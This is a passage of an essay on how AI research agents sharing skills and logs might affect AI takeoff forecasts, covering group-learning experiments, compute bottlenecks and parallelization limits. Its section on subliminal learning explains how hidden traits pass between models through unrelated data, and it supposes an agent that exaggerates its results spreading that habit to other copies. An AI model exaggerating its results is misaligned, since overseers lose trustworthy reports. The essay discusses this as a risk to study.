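| Found the third ingredient on route A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found the third ingredient on route B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
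| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

The connected groups were ahead at first, but their remedies stopped improving after an average of only 35 turns. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery, so the whole group followed the same route. By then, starting on the other route would have lowered their scores.

There were only 12 groups of each kind, and the game was designed to reward combining two routes. The failures are informative for AI, though. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs happened to take the same route, which left them nothing to combine. If each pair independently chooses route A with probability q, the chance of this is

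q³ + (1 − q)³

which is 25% if q is 0.5, 52% if q is 0.8 and 86% if q is 0.95. Copies of one model probably have a stronger common preference than a group of students does, so isolating them may achieve little unless the laboratory also sends them in different directions. Even the students may have had a shared bias. Derex and Boyd suspect that route A was more popular because people liked to combine warm-coloured ingredients.

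Brackbill and Centola (2020) found a similar result in a task closer to AI research. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, they ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical models and adopted other people's solutions only if those solutions were better. The groups with slower communication networks consistently found better solutions.

Other studies disagree about when slow sharing helps. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. Better-connected groups did better, even though the problem had many hills. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's players searched a map for the best spot and could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck on a low hill could still land on a higher one. In the remedy game, each discovery depended on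 earlier ones.

How people use the solutions they see also affects the group's performance. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that groups do better in slow networks when everyone copies the best performer, but better in fast networks when people copy the most common solution among their contacts. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, also distinguish copying a solution from working on one together. In their simulations, groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone, while highly connected groups did best when their members mainly collaborated. But collaboration worked by combining different perspectives, and identical copies have fewer of these to combine.

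AI research probably includes both kinds of problem. Sharing small improvements quickly seems sensible for problems like the nanoGPT speedrun. A new training method that performs badly until someone has worked on it for months is more like the second route in the remedy game. If every agent sees the current best result each morning, few will have a reason to keep working on such a method.

### Traits that spread with skills

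Copying an agent's weights also copies its flaws. Training another agent on its output lets the laboratory remove anything suspicious first, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that some traits can still get through. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with cats, and even adopts an enthusiastic style. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in an open Qwen model. They reported similar results when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, both of which research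 agents also produce.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why the common start matters. Suppose the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change, and the student still has the base weights θ₀. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

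Δ_student = ηJᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows whether the two point in the same direction:

Δ · Δ_student = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative for any input. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst perpendicular to that direction. The teacher's weights also encode the preference for cats. A student with unrelated weights has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

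The argument shows only the direction of the change, which may be too small to notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, the small add-on weights described earlier. If that is right, a laboratory might avoid the effect by fine-tuning in another way. But OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is harder to find out why its models showed the effect so reliably.

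For our 1,000 agents, the main concern would be the spread of a trait more harmful than liking cats. If one agent has learned to exaggerate its results, removing the exaggerated reports from its logs might not stop other agents from picking up the tendency. The agents' common starting weights make it easy to combine their skills, but also make this kind of transfer more likely.

### Can a laboratory keep its copies different?

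Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to modify than brains. This is plausible, since a laboratory can choose what each copy learns, but the measures tested so far have had mixed results.

The easiest remedy is to make each answer more random. Jiang and colleagues tried a method designed to do this without producing nonsense, and 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method may not increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

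They tested five changes to the instructions instead, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to write as a poet with startling imagery. By their scores, the changes made the answers more varied in wording and meaning. With the most effective changes, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify about doubled. They didn't measure whether the answers were good, which matters more for research than for metaphors because trying an unusual experiment may take a week of computing.

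Mixing different models would make their mistakes somewhat less alike. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimate that coming from the same company raises agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same design raises it by about 8. Most of the agreement would remain even if the models differed in both. Models with different origins also can't easily merge their weights, and a laboratory with the best model would have to give some of its chips to weaker ones.

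Sharing can also be slower or less complete. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* simulates groups whose members copy only part of a better solution. Partial copying kept the group more varied and improved its results across different problems and networks, especially where everyone could see everyone else, but groups took longer to settle on a solution.

Most of these studies found that an intermediate amount of contact works best. In the simulations of *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, fully connected groups took 65% longer on average to combine separate discoveries than the least structured networks of the same size. The best number of connections depended on group size, so a rule that suits ten agents might not suit 1,000. In the simulation of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation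 for cumulative culture*, more connections always raised the highest level of development that a group reached, but reduced the number of different innovations. The average payoff was highest with an intermediate number of connections.

Separating the agents slows them down, as the early lead of Derex and Boyd's connected groups shows. The slowdown could be especially large when the agents learn by pooling experience. In the earlier example of a skill with a critical batch of 10,000 attempts, the laboratory can train one model on all the copies' attempts, or divide the copies into ten equal groups that each train their own model.

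| Total copies | Updates needed with one pool (multiple of minimum) | Updates needed with ten pools (multiple of minimum) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |
| 10,000 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |

Separate pools would lose most of the speed gained from pooling in a group of 1,000 agents, but almost none in a group of a million. A very large group can therefore keep several different models with little slowdown, although ten models trained on similar work might still end up thinking alike. Merging the models later would also bring back the interference between their weights.

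Notes are easier to share selectively than weight updates, because training on one group's experience may pass on its preferences about what to try next along with the facts it has learned. With notes, the laboratory could warn every agent about corrupted data at once, since all of them benefit from avoiding the failure. It could hold back the news that one approach is ahead until agents working on other approaches have had time to develop them. Derex and Boyd warn that small isolated groups of people can lose knowledge, but a laboratory can save its agents' logs and release them later.

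## How would shared learning change a takeoff forecast?

Takeoff models have no separate term for shared learning, so a forecaster who expects it to help must change an existing term. Three terms are reasonable candidates. Depending on which one the forecaster changes, the same gain can have almost no effect or speed up research by half.

### Three places in a model

Sharing could raise λ, the exponent that sets the parallelization penalty, by keeping agents from repeating each other's failed runs. This benefit grows with the number of copies, since an agent working alone has no one else's runs to repeat.

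Shared learning could also make every copy more skilled. Once a laboratory has trained a model to diagnose corrupted data, even a single copy works faster. The percentage gain is the same for ten copies as for a million.

Or shared learning could improve research taste. Copies trained on the logs of thousands of experiments might choose better experiments to run, so that each one contributes more to progress.

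This example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice matters. A project has one agent and just enough chips that extra labour and extra computing would help equally, and its rate of progress is set at 1. The project then gets 10,000 copies of the agent but no more chips.

| What sharing changes | Calculation | Researchers the copies count as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (λ stays at 0.5) | 10,000^0.5 | 100 |
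| Every copy is 1.5 times as productive | 1.5 × 10,000^0.5 | 150 |
| λ rises to 0.6 | 10,000^0.6 | 251 |

Better taste would leave the count at 100 but make the experiments yield more. In the middle row, skill counts like extra thinking speed, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. If an agent with 1.5 times the skill were worth only as much as 1.5 agents, the penalty would apply to the gain too, and the copies would count as 122.

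A gain in skill could be much larger than 1.5-fold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee rather than its median one. Copying weights could bring every agent up to the level of the best one, which no company can do with its staff. But copies start out identical, unlike human researchers, whose skills vary enormously, so the best copy can pass on only what it gained from extra training.

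### What the chips allow

The count of researchers is only half of the calculation, because their ideas need testing. Economists often combine two inputs with the following formula, here with equal weights:

output = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the labour after the penalty, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the two inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^0.5 · L^0.5, the version in Forethought's takeoff simulations. Below 0, a shortage of either input holds back the whole project.

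With K fixed at 1 and ρ at −0.4, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output can never exceed

0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−2.5) = 5.7

however many copies the laboratory runs. The 10,000 copies that count as 100 researchers already make progress 3.9 times as fast as the single agent. The gain in skill raises this to 4.1. The higher λ, which adds the equivalent of 151 researchers, raises it only to 4.4.

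A 1.5-fold gain in the value of each experiment raises output from 3.9 to 5.9. Output can exceed the old limit because better experiments also raise the limit, to 8.5. The calculation multiplies the whole result by taste, as the AI Futures Model does. If better taste only made each experiment count as 1.5 experiments, K would be 1.5 and output would be 5.5, still well above the other two cases.

Copies also use chips that could have run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory short of computing power should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher. This goes too far if people also lack time to write code and read results. Still, because of this tradeoff, a forecaster who believes in a tight compute bottleneck should ask first whether sharing improves the copies'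 ideas, and then whether it lets more of them work in parallel.

The three gains in the comparison are invented, so they don't show that better taste is easy to get. As the evidence on research showed, nobody has yet trained taste from pooled logs.

### How scarce are chips?

Researchers at Epoch AI took the value of −0.4 from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a bottleneck this strong would end any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also said they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

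Economic estimates of this value run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Forethought thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0, and considers a limit below 10 times implausible. Compared with a washing-machine factory, a laboratory with unlimited labour has more ways to use it. It could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of its code. Agents might learn several of these skills from each other's logs.

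Forethought has other reasons to distrust the factory figures. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. Studies of longer periods find higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms learn to organise work around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days. The factory data also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The survey answer of six times exceeds the limit of 5.7 times that a ρ of −0.4 implies for unlimited labour. If the surveyed researchers were assuming the same stock of chips, either their guess is too high or −0.4 is too low for gains in skill.

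Forethought says that whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 makes little difference to early takeoff. But by its own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 32 at ρ = 0 and only 10 at ρ = −0.2.

There is one direct estimate from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by changing their computing per employee by σ%, then

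ρ = 1 − 1/σ

They found a σ of 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.61. On this estimate labour replaces computing easily, and there is no bottleneck.

They then changed one assumption, replacing computing with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest AI models, because useful tests may have to grow as models do. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

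Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both results, which rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. They relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Forethought doubts that large experiments are the bottleneck, because the number that could be run worldwide has fallen over the past decade while algorithms have kept improving.

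The next table puts the 10,000 copies through the whole range of estimates.

| ρ | No extra sharing | Higher skill | Higher λ | Better experiments | Limit for labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 35 | 52 | 86 | 53 | none |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 15 | none |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 2 |
| σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

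The same four companies' data are therefore compatible with 10,000 copies working 35 times as fast as one agent or no faster. What is most useful to share also depends on how easily labour can replace chips. If it can do so easily, cutting waste in a large group helps most, but if it can't, almost the only useful thing to share is better judgement about what to test.

### A one-time gain or faster growth

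The table shows how fast research goes at one moment, but a takeoff forecast also depends on what happens as software improves. Forethought separates the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to later research and the distance to the limits of software. It gives a 60% chance that AI improving its own software would compress more than three years of progress into one year. Shared learning could affect the initial speed-up without changing the returns to later research.

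Recall that when copies do the research and their number grows with software quality A, software grows at the rate

c · A^(λ−β)

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A lesson that makes every copy 1.5 times as productive raises c. It speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, but leaves the exponent alone, and so leaves r, the ratio λ/β, where it was. Removing the years that newcomers spend learning the job is also a gain of this sort, because a laboratory can only remove them once.

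Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.625, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling of software then lowers the growth rate by about 8%. A one-time gain that doubled c would double the growth rate at first, but the rate would return to its original level after eight more doublings of software. If sharing instead raised λ to 0.7 permanently, r would be 1.12, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 5%.

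In the next table, the first doubling takes four months without sharing. The last row leaves out the immediate boost that a higher λ would also bring, so it shows only the effect of the exponent.

| | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra sharing (r = 0.8) | 4 months | 8.7 months | 61 months | 206 months |
| One-time gain (c doubles, r = 0.8) | 2 months | 4.4 months | 30 months | 103 months |
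| Lasting rise in λ (r = 1.12) | 4 months | 2.5 months | 32 months | 51 months |

After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the one-time gain and the lasting rise have saved about the same amount of time. Reaching the twentieth doubling takes half as long with the lasting rise as with the one-time gain. If a laboratory reported a sudden jump in research speed after connecting its agents, forecasters would therefore learn little about which of the two had happened. They would need to see whether later doublings took more or less time.

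### What a lasting rise in λ would take

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 requires the advantage of sharing to keep growing with the size of the group. A group of N copies that share what they learn would have to achieve N^0.2 times as much as N agents that share only as people do. That is 2.5 times as much with 100 copies, 6.3 times with 10,000 and 16 times with a million. If the advantage stopped growing at 6.3 times, the laboratory would have a valuable one-time gain, but λ for further growth would drop back to 0.5.

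The evidence on pooling gives reasons to expect such a stop. Once a training batch is large enough, adding copies barely speeds up the learning of a given skill, and copies that think alike repeat each other's ideas. A lasting rise would probably need a steady supply of new skills to learn and a way to keep the copies different as their number grew.

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the returns, r, by 1.4, which would take them from 0.8 to 1.12. For progress to speed up as a result, the original 0.8 must also already account for the chips that experiments need. If it doesn't, giving labour and experiments equal weight halves the exponent on labour, so r would be 0.4 when λ is 0.5 and 0.56 when λ is 0.7. Progress would slow down in both cases, and λ would have to exceed 1.25 to prevent that. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing about two-thirds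 of the weight, which cuts the returns to about a third of their previous value and puts them below 1. Raising λ to 0.7 would make up for only part of such a cut.

With ρ below 0 the difficulty is greater still. Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would explode if the chips stayed fixed. With their exponents rewritten as λ and β, the conditions are:

| How labour and computing combine | Condition for an explosion |
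|---|---|
| ρ above 0 | λ > β |
| ρ equal to 0 | λ × labour's weight > β |
| ρ below 0 | β < 0 |

The last row does not contain λ, so even if copies shared everything they knew without any waste, progress would explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

This conclusion may not hold, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If each doubling of software doubles both the labour and the experiments, their combined output also doubles, whatever ρ is. The condition then goes back to λ > β, and sharing would matter again. But this doesn't work if experiments have to be near the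 size of the largest models, because better software then raises the effective size of the largest training run and of the experiments equally, and the number of experiments stays the same.

That limit would loosen if small experiments could predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can extrapolate from tests a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. Agents trained on many pairs of small and large runs might learn to extrapolate better than people. A fixed improvement would be another one-time gain. To change whether progress accelerates, the agents would have to keep improving, so that ever smaller tests were enough.

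How much the rise in λ would change a forecast also depends on the forecast's starting estimate of the returns to software research. Tadepalli lists published central estimates, including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Progress accelerates when returns are above 1, and multiplying by 1.4 moves only the chess figure past that threshold, to 1.16. The other two are already above it, so anyone who trusts them already expects acceleration, and sharing would make it faster.

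In Tadepalli's simulations, the returns on the amount of AI work done per chip are above 1 in 56% of draws. If those draws follow a log-normal distribution, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase that share to about 72%, and raising it to 0.7 would increase it to about 82%. He also requires a condition on how fast AI takes over new tasks, and both conditions hold in 49% of draws. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. It does suggest that the forecast is close enough to the threshold for a lasting change in λ to matter.

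### A ceiling on parallel work

A fixed λ also implies that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed, however small λ is. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory that tries to double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring engineers. No number of engineers would be enough, because finding, installing and testing improvements takes time and usually has to be done several times.

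His July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and put the results back together, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In simplified form,

useful research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input that current tools can use at once)

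Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than tools, which would explain why standard models could leave out the ceiling. Automation could make tools the scarcer input by increasing the number of researchers much faster than tools improve.

He distinguishes three cases. If the tools improve at least as fast as the research input grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

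One can think of the ceiling as a limit on how much software can improve in a month. If doubling software quality also doubles the limit, the largest possible monthly improvement stays the same in percentage terms, so growth at the limit is exponential. Faster-than-exponential growth requires the limit to more than double each time quality doubles.

Identical weights and shared logs would let more copies than people work together usefully. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain, but there would still be a ceiling on the number of useful copies. Suppose that today's tools can keep 1,000 copies usefully busy and that sharing raises this to 5,000. With λ at 0.5, the useful copies count as 71 researchers instead of 32, so research labour more than doubles. A million copies would count as 1,000 researchers in the standard model, but here they still count as 71 because only 5,000 are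 useful. If the number of copies doubled every month, they would reach the higher ceiling just over two months after the lower one.

One possible reply is that sharing brings more than a one-time gain. Better methods for merging, distillation and training on pooled logs are a form of parallelization technology, and AI agents could work on improving them. If copies could exchange rich internal states and keep learning as they worked, coordination might no longer be a limit. This would make sharing central to Trammell's model, since the speed at which these methods improve would help determine which of the three cases applies.

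The reply is strongest for coordination and weakest for steps that must happen in order. Trammell notes that shortening an experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips. Agents could learn to design shorter experiments, but only up to a point.

Another reply is that a ceiling on how many copies can work together doesn't limit how good each copy is, and Trammell himself lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AIs could develop taste faster than people do. They also presumably wouldn't leave a leading laboratory to found a competitor, and he says that in some economic models this alone would help technology enormously.

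Nobody knows how high the ceiling is for AI research. Besides the experiment with growing groups of agents, Trammell's paper suggests studying the history of the nanoGPT speedrun. If past improvements worked independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If each one helped only once earlier ones were in place, a larger group would have had to wait for those, however well its members shared what they knew.

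### What the trend already includes

A forecaster who adds a bonus for shared learning also risks counting part of it twice. Developers have long trained models on pooled data, and this contributed to the progress used to estimate r.

How much this matters depends on whether pooling improved during the period the estimates cover. The returns, r, compare the growth rate of software with that of research input. A pooling method that developers used in the same way throughout contributes nothing to growth, so it can't have raised r. If developers kept finding better ways to pool experience, those gains are part of measured software progress, and extending the trend means assuming that similar gains will continue.

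In that case the trend may even be too optimistic. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold), while research staff grew by 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives his return of 1.07. Suppose that a tenth of the growth in efficiency came from better pooling, and that this source then stopped contributing. Efficiency would grow by 0.83 and the return would fall to 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. Shared learning would then be a reason to lower the forecast, because its largest gains would already have happened.

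Gains from more data are harder to classify than gains from better methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* considers the objection that AI progress has depended on exponential growth in training data, and that this growth can't continue. It answers that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data. By this definition, a model that improves only because 1,000 agents supplied more logs has used more data, and its software is no better. A forecaster could then add the benefit separately without counting it twice, but would also have to subtract the chips used to produce the logs.

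Real measurements don't separate the two neatly. Tadepalli's main source for efficiency measures the fall in the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware. Better training data, including data written by other models, would reduce the computing needed just as a better algorithm would. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in software gains, which would show how much of the measured progress comes from better data.

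Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same benefit twice within a model. If agents waste fewer runs because every copy has learned to diagnose failures, the forecaster can enter the benefit as a higher λ or as higher skill. Entering it as both would make the 10,000 copies in the illustration count as 377 researchers instead of 150 or 251. Double counting is also possible for taste in the AI Futures Model, which projects taste from how quickly earlier AIs passed through the human range. Those AIs had also learned from pooled data, so a bonus would be justified only if pooling improved taste faster than before.

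The past record can't include the effect of pooling among the researchers themselves, because they were human. A forecaster could add that effect without counting it twice, as long as the estimate of the initial speed-up doesn't already include it.
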